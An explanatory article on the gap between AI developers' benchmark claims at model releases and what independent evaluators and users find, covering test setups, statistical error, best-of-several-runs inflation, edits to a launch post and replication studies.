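# What AI developers claim at a model release and what independent tests and users find

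## The evidence that appears around a model release

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build large AI models release new versions every few months. These models are trained programs that take in text and images and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. On release day, the developer publishes a launch post, a web page that announces the model and describes what it does better than its predecessors. The post usually includes a table of benchmark scores and testimonials from customers who tried the model early. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with known answers or a collection of software bugs to fix. Along with the post, the developer publishes a system card, a much longer technical document on its tests and safety findings.

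Other people then try the model and publish findings that often disagree with the launch post and with one another. Some of the disagreement comes from bias and chance, but much of it arises because people measured different things under the same name.

### The course of a release

Before a release, some developers send journalists a draft of the launch post under embargo, meaning the journalists agree not to publish before a set time. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and kept changing scores even after the post was live, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

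Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 is an example. According to Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Anthropic's developer account on X posted the new price and speed at 19:04 UTC and a table of fourteen benchmarks thirty seconds later. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), listed feats from pre-release testing, such as producing a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It also made softer claims, such as that testers found the model wrote more clearly. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the system card covered biological and cyber risks and safeguards, among other topics, and included a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside evaluation group.

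The first review appeared almost immediately. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, timestamped 19:14, described a series of long experiments with the model. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had used the model before its launch. Vonk's article, posted a minute later, discussed the benchmark table and stated that Vonk had not yet used the model. By 19:55, Franzen (2026) had published a full press story, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, with figures from the system card and quotations from the testimonials. At that point, nobody without early access could have used Fable 5.2 for more than 51 minutes.

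Outside scores came next. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on all the major models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on its Intelligence Index and ranks first of 74 models. That score was public by November 11, when O'Shei (2026) wrote about it in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. Outside scores sometimes appear on launch day, as when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its result for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which it had evaluated with Anthropic before the release.

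Users start reporting their experiences within hours of a release and continue for weeks, and opinion can shift a lot over that time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* repeats its columnist's rule that the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on a Thursday and withdrew older models from ChatGPT. Users complained about broken routines and the loss of a personality they liked, and by Sunday the company had promised to bring back one of the old models.

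### Who produces the evidence, and why

Most of the evidence in the weeks around a model release consists of the developer's own scores, scores from outside tests, blind public votes, early-access reports and user reports.

The developer's scores come from teams inside the company, and a top ranking helps the company win customers and, as Forlini notes, sometimes hire engineers. But the people who built a model know best how to get good work out of it, so their scores give a useful idea of what it can do under favourable conditions. For a model with restricted access, they may be the only scores available.

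The outside scores come from third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. Artificial Analysis is a business whose investors include Andrew Ng, as an article from his company DeepLearning.AI discloses (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). Epoch AI is a research group that runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from leaderboards and primary sources. Evaluators gain readers and reputation from their scores, and those that want to publish on launch day also need early access from the developer. Their scores are useful for comparing models because an evaluator can test every model with the same prompts and tools. But a uniform test may suit some models better than others, so it can miss what a model does when the prompts and tools are tuned for it.

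Several websites collect blind public votes, and Chatbot Arena is the best known. A visitor types a request, receives two answers without learning which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Elo method, which is also used to rate chess players. Visitors get free use of good models, and the operator gets traffic and a large record of what people ask for and prefer. The votes can show which answers people like when brand names can't sway them. They are weaker evidence of correctness, because a voter may be unable to check an answer.

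Early-access reports come from people and firms the developer lets use the model before its release. They include independent writers like Mollick, publications, and customers whose praise the developer publishes. Every's *Fable 5.1 Vibe Check*, a launch-day review, is based on about a week of testing across coding, writing and office work. In the Fable 5.2 launch, an engineer at the software company Vercel reported that projects that had taken weeks of pushing with other models were finished in a few days. Franzen points out that Anthropic selected the testimonials. Early access lets testers publish first, which is valuable to anyone who depends on an audience. Their reports draw on extended use and varied tasks, and can include detail that a benchmark table has no room for. Mollick had the model plan a business, rebuild a 1941 literature course and write games for a tiny keyboard, and described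 where its taste failed as well as where it succeeded.

User reports come from everyone else, who may write for attention, to help others, or out of annoyance. Willison (2026) wrote *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* after about five and a half hours with an earlier Fable model, without early access. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) reused one of Mollick's prompts a day after the launch. The result took 15 minutes and about 5% of a week's allowance on a $20-a-month plan, and Turner warned that real biology work would probably trigger the model's safeguards. User reports are strongest on such details because they describe the product as paying customers get it. A single report can establish that something happened, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

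### What a score is a score of

Benchmark tables put a percentage under a model's name, but the percentage depends on the test setup as well as the model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, gave Forlini a list of what the setup includes, and most of the parts below are on it. The examples for effort, task set and grader come from Vonk's and Franzen's accounts of the Fable 5.2 launch.

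| Part of the setup | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | The saved version of the model that took the test | A developer tests a version from October and releases a slightly later one in November |
| Reasoning effort | A setting for how much the model thinks before it answers | On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scores 45.3% at High effort and 49.1% at Xhigh |
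| Harness | The software around the model, which sets its tools, its memory between steps and its prompts | For version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave models a command line and the web, and no other tools |
| Task set | The exact tasks in the test | Different labs used different tasks for the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench |
| Grader | Whoever or whatever marks the answers, and by which rule | On the office-work test AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 beats its sibling Opus 5.5 on written requirements and loses to it in head-to-head ranking |

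The effort setting also affects the cost of an answer. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at High and $44.70 at Max, the top setting. The model scored lower at Max than at Xhigh.

The infrastructure used to run a benchmark can also affect a model's score. Anthropic reported on its engineering blog that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, did not match the official leaderboard because its system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded its allotted computing resources. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instability at the companies that serve models over the internet are the largest source of evaluation errors and, together with differences in setup, make any two scores on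 the same benchmark hard to compare.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 may well not share a scale. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but the index had ten tests when the company scored Fable 5, the model before both, and nine when it scored Fable 5.2. The lower score therefore may not mean that Fable 5.2 is a step backwards.

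### How much of a lead can be chance

Suppose that two models took a test under identical setups. Their scores can still differ by luck, because the questions are only a sample of those that the benchmark's makers could have asked. Where every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1−p), and averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n.

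If a model gets 85% on 198 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual rule of two standard errors either way puts the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions between 80% and 90%. A rival's score of 88% falls inside that range. The gap between the models is even less certain because both scores contribute error. If the errors are independent, the gap's standard error is about 3.4 points, which is more than the 3-point lead. Someone with both models' answers can compare them question by question and often get a smaller error, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't.

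Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, set out this approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and remarked that ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks noticeably lacked such error bars. Questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, are not independent, so Miller recommends a version of the standard error that allows for the grouping. Small tests are a worse problem for the formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and cites a tool-use benchmark with only 20. If a model gets all 20 right, p = 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. For a score of 85% on 198 questions, the formula is only slightly off. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 79% to 89%.

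This arithmetic doesn't account for the test setup. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run. That variation is in addition to differences due to chance in which questions a test includes.

### Three questions about one number

Arguments about whether a launch post was fair tend to run together three questions which can have different answers for the same model.

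One question about a reported number is whether the developer got it in the way it describes. Another tester can check this by repeating the run, if the developer has described the setup well enough and the model is available.

A published score may not apply to the product people can use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Vonk noticed that in the cybersecurity and biology rows of Anthropic's table, the figures in the Fable column are for Mythos. Those figures may be accurate, but Fable subscribers won't get that performance.

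Safeguards also complicate outside testing. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards refused some benchmark questions, and testers could either count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators chose a "pure" measurement of the model alone, while others chose a "practical" one that included refusals and substitutions. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on the older model in roughly 8% of tasks. With Fable 5.1, older models produced about 4% of the output. Scores that include these substitutions measure what a customer gets, which is not quite what the model can do by itself.

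Even a correct score for the right product may not predict how useful the model will be to a given person. Fable 5.2 earned its 65 at Max effort, where tasks took an average of 44 minutes and cost an average of $26.54. O'Shei concluded that it suits overnight work, such as going through legal documents, but not a person who is waiting for a reply. A week after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), but that it was the model to use for hard or very long tasks. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities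 index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

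## How developers produce the scores they announce

Before a developer publishes a score in a launch table, its staff choose the benchmark, the checkpoint, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the competing models to list alongside its own. Even if they make all these choices honestly, the table can overstate how good their model is, because picking the best result tends to select for luck as well as ability.

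OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a post titled *GPT-6 Astra*. The post has a table of 40 rows, and OpenAI explains in the footnotes how it arrived at many of the scores.

### Which benchmarks appear

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark that eleven large developers named in release announcements during 2025. They chose the developers by their standing on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford University's AI Index. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. They found 139 releases, 112 of which named at least one benchmark, and 231 different benchmarks in all.

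A reader comparing two companies' launch posts may find few benchmarks in common. Of the benchmarks counted, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

Developers choose different benchmarks partly because their models do different things. The dataset includes models that make images, audio and video, and a speech model would not be tested on fixing software bugs. The dataset also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the choice of benchmarks is becoming more or less uniform. Baack and colleagues also found that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they scored their own models, and that OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. More than half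 of the 36 dated from 2025, compared with 28% of all the benchmarks in the data. A company may have to write a test because no public one covers what it cares about, but its knowledge of what its models are good at could bias the test in their favour.

Developers seem to keep using a popular benchmark even after its faults are known. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's announcements came after that report.

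A developer that chooses which benchmarks to publish by their results can show a lead where none exists. Suppose two equally good models are compared on many benchmarks, and the gap between them on each has a standard error of 3.4 points, the figure calculated earlier for a test of 198 questions. By chance, each model will come out ahead on about half of them. If one developer publishes only the benchmarks its model wins, the average published lead will be √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, which is 2.7 points.

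The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows. Another company's model appears in 27 of them and beats Astra in five. The launch-day copy of the page opened more selectively, with charts of five benchmarks, and Astra leads on all five.

OpenAI also claims more in the text of its post than its table supports. It called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, although Claude Fable 5 narrowly beats it on both FrontierCode rows. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's table gives 67.0 for Astra and 68.1 for Claude Opus 5, and leaves the cell for Fable 5.1 blank. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, puts Fable 5.1 first on that index with 70. OpenAI may simply not have had the number in time, but the cell was still blank in the September 5 copy of the post. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,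 but not on software engineering*, using Epoch AI's data, in which Astra scored 164 on the software index and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Which version, at which effort

A model's name can cover several versions. OpenAI says in a footnote that "GPT-5.6 Sol", Astra's predecessor, refers to the version in its programming interface and work products, and that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different one. It ran its own models in its research environment or through the programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. As far as anyone can tell, these differences are small, but such differences can be larger. Forlini recalls that Meta denied inflating Llama 4's scores in 2025 by testing an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

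OpenAI's most sweeping choice is to report the highest score at any reasoning effort for every result, according to a note under the table. The Astra column may therefore mix effort levels from row to row, and a customer who uses one setting throughout should expect somewhat worse results overall than the column shows. Some of the difference is real, since more thinking usually helps. But where extra thinking no longer helps, testing at several effort levels is equivalent to repeating the same test, and the highest score is higher than the others only by chance.

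Developers can also adjust the test conditions. On FrontierCode, which grades whether a software project would accept the model's code, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test, and the instructions resemble those Astra receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models, and says this made little difference.

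*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of model training, describes how benchmarks also shape a model during development. Teams "hillclimb" on a set of target benchmarks, improving the model on them step by step, and keep other benchmarks aside as a check. No company discloses which benchmarks it uses for which purpose. If a team picks its final checkpoint partly because it did well on a benchmark and then announces that same result, the score includes any luck that helped the checkpoint get picked.

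### What the best of several runs is worth

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same model on the same questions scores a little differently each time. Let μ be its average score over endless reruns and σ the standard deviation, or typical size, of the difference between one run and that average. If these differences follow a normal curve, the best of k independent runs comes out on average at

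$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The factor kφ(z)Φ(z)^(k−1) is the probability density for one of the k runs landing at z while the others land lower. With a single run, c is zero, so the expected score equals the true score. With five runs c is about 1.16, and with ten it is about 1.54.

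The size of this effect depends on σ. Lambert reports that in the project behind the open model Olmo 3, most tests of this kind had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points when the setup stayed the same. The table gives the resulting inflation in percentage points.

| Runs made, best one reported | c | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
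| 5 | 1.16 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

The last column uses the standard error of a score of 85% on 198 questions, which is 2.5 points. This is too high for plain reruns, because much of that error comes from which questions are in the test, and a rerun uses the same ones. If a model always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the same 10% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the rest, its average is 85%. Only about 20 answers can change between runs, so σ is 1.1 points. The best of five runs would average about 86.3%, and the best of ten about 86.7%. The full 2.5 points applies when each attempt uses new questions, for example when a developer tries several similar benchmarks and reports only the highest score.

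A difference of a point or two can change which model leads a launch table, because the gaps between models are often smaller than that. Suppose a developer reports the best of five runs for its own model and a single run for an equally good rival. Each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the developer's model comes out ahead five times in six. If the developer reports the best of ten runs, its model comes out ahead ten times in eleven.

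Reporting the best score from several prompts or effort levels also inflates the result through luck, but part of the gain may be real, because a better prompt can improve a model's performance. Only that part will remain when the test is repeated. A developer can separate the real gain from luck by choosing the setup first and then running it again for the published score. Averaging also helps, because the mean of five runs has no upward bias and less than half the error of a single run.

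OpenAI seems to average at least some of its results. Its internal version of ExploitBench, another hacking test, has 20 tasks, so a score of 5.5% equals 1.1 tasks, which suggests several attempts per task. But the footnotes don't give the number of attempts, and for most rows they don't say whether there was more than one. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much a particular score is inflated. Lambert advises treating models from different companies as equal when their announced scores are close, which is crude but hard to improve on using a launch post alone.

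### Which rivals appear, and whose numbers they are

Developers can get a rival model's score by testing the model themselves or by copying a number from another source. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) counted how often they do each in technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The sample was 40 reports drawn at random within each period from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used software library. Two AI models coded each report separately and quoted a passage for each judgement. A script checked that the quotations were in the reports, and a third AI model settled disagreements.

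In 8 of the 40 reports, the developers reran all the models they compared against under the same setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the rival scores from other reports. Only 8 reports included any evaluation by a third party. Copying is sometimes the only option, but readers then can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models, the test procedures or both.

No person has yet checked the coding, although the two AI coders agreed on these three items in 82% to 93% of cases. The sample also goes back to 2020, when some of the "releases" were closer to ordinary research papers. These older papers don't account for the result, since full reruns appear in only 6 of the 26 reports from 2024 or later, compared with 8 of all 40. If anything, the sample probably makes developers' practices look better than they are, because almost half of the models in the library had no linked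 paper and so could not be included, and open-weight rivals are the easiest kind to rerun. Türkoğlu also found that only 4 of the 40 reports state more than one training run, but that concerns chance differences between training runs, not how often the developers tested the finished model.

This study doesn't cover the big companies' launch posts, but the Claude columns in the Astra table show the same mixture. The Claude scores for OSWorld, a computer-use test, are ones that the test's creators reproduced. Those for BenchCAD, a design test, reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on a health benchmark and used one of its own models as the grader. On ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, the "Fable" scores are from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Three biology and chemistry rows have no Fable score because, OpenAI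 says, Fable refuses most of the questions.

OpenAI discloses all of this, and some of it makes the comparison fairer, but two numbers in the same column can still have been produced in quite different ways. This can also affect comparisons between Astra and OpenAI's own Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the standard one, while Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness.

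Some rivals hardly appear in the table. Google's only model there, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has scores in 8 of the 40 rows. Meta has no column, although Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as Astra on the coding index.

Chan criticized these habits well before Astra, in a 2024 review of that period's launches titled *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's year-old scores for the original GPT-4. Claude scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. OpenAI had reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a general knowledge test after letting it reason in steps, and listed it beside the scores of rivals tested without that help. Tested the way the rivals were, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI had also reported results for only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's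 earlier post.

The complaint that developers compare new models with outdated rivals applies less in this case, because OpenAI compared Astra with Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model at the time. Developers still test models under unequal conditions and select which benchmarks to report. Tiny leads also persist. Chan argued that differences below one point mean little, and Fable 5, Opus 5 and Astra scored 53.5%, 53.4% and 53.3% on the main FrontierCode test. Chan's observation that headline claims mislead, while specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, has also held up.

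### The edits to the Astra post

Astra's reported scores changed between the embargoed draft that journalists received and the live post. Forlini reconstructed the changes from copies of the page in an internet archive. The draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live post gave it more than 99.9%. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then withdrew it. The company first blamed a fault in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. OpenAI's account on X posted the link at 3:32 p.m., though many readers still got an error message.

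The first archived copy dates from 2:23 p.m. By about 5:20 p.m., when the page was loading properly, results on five benchmarks had changed. The table shows those results through the September 5 copy.

| Figure | First copy | Changed to | September 5 | The change made Astra look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | better |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | worse |
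| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | better |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | better |
| Sol, recent-flaws version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | worse |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | worse |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | worse |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | better |

"Worse" here includes changes that narrow Astra's lead over a rival or over its own predecessor. Fable's mathematics score went back up in two steps and was 83% when Forlini's article appeared on September 4.

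TNW judged that the edits mostly favoured OpenAI. That is true of the two most striking ones, the halved hallucination rate and the ten-point drop for Fable in mathematics, but counted line by line, the changes split evenly. The changes that lasted add 0.2 points to Astra's coding score and between 1.5 and 1.9 points to the scores of two Anthropic models, so the final table is, if anything, slightly more favourable to Anthropic than the first. Astra's lead in mathematics looked larger on the first evening than it did two days later, and the journalists who cover a release read the post on launch day.

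OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Separate research teams calculate their own metrics and send them to a central team for publication, so late corrections are plausible. Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, also defended the company, saying that some updates were unsurprising because every part of the test setup is typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

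Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps the marketing. They also criticised OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for giving almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The card covers hallucinations in about one page.

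The missing number of questions matters for deciding who is right. If the test had 200 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be luck. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be under 0.3 points, and luck could not explain the drop. Astra's and Sol's rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then both rose again. That looks more like a change in the questions or the grading than a lucky rerun of Astra.

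The mathematics scores are easier to interpret, because every percentage in that row fits a test of 41 problems to within rounding. If the test did have 41 problems, Fable's fall from 87.8% to 78% means it solved four fewer, and Sol solved one fewer. A different run or effort level could plausibly account for either drop, but not for OpenAI's choice to use the lower figures for a day, which the company hasn't explained.

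OpenAI's two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench score support different figures. It told Forlini that it might go back from 11.5% to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. When it did go back, it added a footnote that called the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which real customers at the top setting wouldn't face, and gave 11.5% as the score with fewer limits. Astra scored 39% on the same test, about seven times the lower figure and a bit over three times the higher one.

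None of this establishes that OpenAI went looking for better numbers. The edits that hurt Astra and the reversals are evidence that it wasn't simply doing so, although some of the reversals came only after a reporter had started asking questions. Honest corrections can also bias the results. If staff recheck only the disappointing scores, the published scores will tend to rise even if every fix is right. An outsider can't rule this out without a record of what the company checked and why. Chen made a similar suggestion, that a company revising a published score should report what changed in the test. In the September 5 copy, OpenAI had done so for ExploitBench but not for the hallucination or FrontierMath figures.

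## How often outside tests reproduce the announced scores

Outsiders can check an announced score by running the same benchmark on the same model, even if they don't know how the developer arrived at it. On well-known question-and-answer tests, outside scores are usually within a few points of the announced ones. The best-known failure to reproduce a score involves OpenAI's o3, which scored about 15 points lower on a mathematics benchmark after its release than when OpenAI announced it.

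### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch AI compared announced scores on this test with its own measurements for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It chose the model from each developer that had scored highest in its own tests. Mistral had not announced a score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

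| Model | Announced (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
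| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column comes from a one-sample z-test, which divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch's score. For GPT-5 this gives

$$z = \frac{85.7 - 84.5}{2.2} \approx 0.55$$

If OpenAI's score came from the same distribution as Epoch's, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 59% of the time. By convention, a difference is significant when that probability is below 5%, which means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model's z is close to either threshold. Epoch concluded that most announced scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation seems to be rare.

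The test could easily miss a moderate exaggeration, though. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a gap has to reach 4.9 points to count as significant. If a developer's score were 4.9 points too high, the test would detect it only about half the time. The score would have to be 7 points too high for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Rival models are often a point or two apart in launch tables, so a developer could overstate a score by enough to change the ranking and still pass.

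Epoch's standard error is also too large for this comparison. OpenAI and Epoch gave GPT-5 the same questions, so chance differences between their scores come only from the randomness of individual runs, as with a developer's own reruns.

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of it. By the formula given earlier, a single run scoring 84.5% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.57 points. Epoch's error is only 2.2 because it averages repeated runs, which reduces the randomness of the runs but not the error from the choice of questions. Let B be the error from the choice of questions and σ the randomness of one run. If Epoch ran GPT-5 16 times, as Epoch AI does for most models on this benchmark, then

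$$B^2 + \sigma^2 = 2.57^2, \qquad B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{16} = 2.2^2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a σ of about 1.4 points. If OpenAI announced the score from a single run, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 × √(1 + 1/16), or about 1.4 points, and GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points could easily be luck. If OpenAI also averaged 16 runs, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the same gap is statistically significant. Epoch's data don't include the number of runs behind each announced score, so they can't show whether any single model's gap is luck.

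Leaving out Mistral, which didn't produce its own figure, six of the seven announced scores are higher than Epoch's. The average gap is 1.1 points, and a t-test on the seven gaps gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points. The difference is therefore probably consistent, but small. Reporting the best of three runs would be enough to produce it, since that adds about 1.2 points on average when σ is 1.4.

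It could also mean that Epoch's setup brings out slightly less of the models' ability than the developers' setups do. Epoch acknowledges that its test can't detect a bias in its own method, and there is some evidence of one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured two of the same models and got 86.9% for GPT-5 and 72.6% for DeepSeek R1. Both scores are higher than Epoch's and slightly higher than the ones OpenAI and DeepSeek announced.

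### Failed replications and their causes

By choosing one model per developer, Epoch AI left out at least one clear failure. Anthropic announced a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with an error of 3 points. The same z-test would give a z of 3.3. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words).

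Google's models have had smaller shortfalls. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's forum, a developer asked how to reproduce announced scores of 82.8% and 86.4%, because Artificial Analysis's results and the developer's own were both 3 to 4 points lower. The 86.4% figure matches the Gemini 2.5 Pro score in Epoch's table, where the gap is only 1.6 points.

Testers word the prompt differently even on a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI tried several combinations of prompt and temperature on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

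The company that hosts a model can affect its score much more. Epoch ran the open-weight model GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst, because of faults such as cut-off answers and length limits lower than advertised. A tester who used a bad host could wrongly conclude that the developer had reported double the real score.

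Connection failures also lower scores in outside tests. Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on 290 mathematics problems and marked ten wrong because the connection still failed after repeated attempts, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model scored 38%, so it would probably have solved about four of the ten, which would have raised its score by a little over one point.

Reproducing GPQA scores has also become less useful as models have improved. GPT-6 Astra now has the best score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%. A developer whose model really scores 96% can't exaggerate by more than four points. The standard error at that level is about 1.4 points, so Epoch's test would miss an exaggeration of up to 2.7 of those four points.

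### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch built with professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said o3 could solve over 25% of the problems. Every other model scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

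Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI's test probably used 180 problems and Epoch's used 290, so the scores had standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The gap is four times its standard error, which would be 3.7 points even if the two sets had no problems in common.

Epoch offered three possible explanations. OpenAI may have let the model do more computing, used a more powerful harness, or tested it on a different version of the problem set. OpenAI and another evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, gave a fourth explanation, that the released o3 was not the same model as the one from December.

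The evidence for extra computing is strong, because OpenAI mentioned it at the time. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying on the December livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". That became the headline score, but OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that roughly matches Epoch's, so OpenAI had apparently measured both itself.

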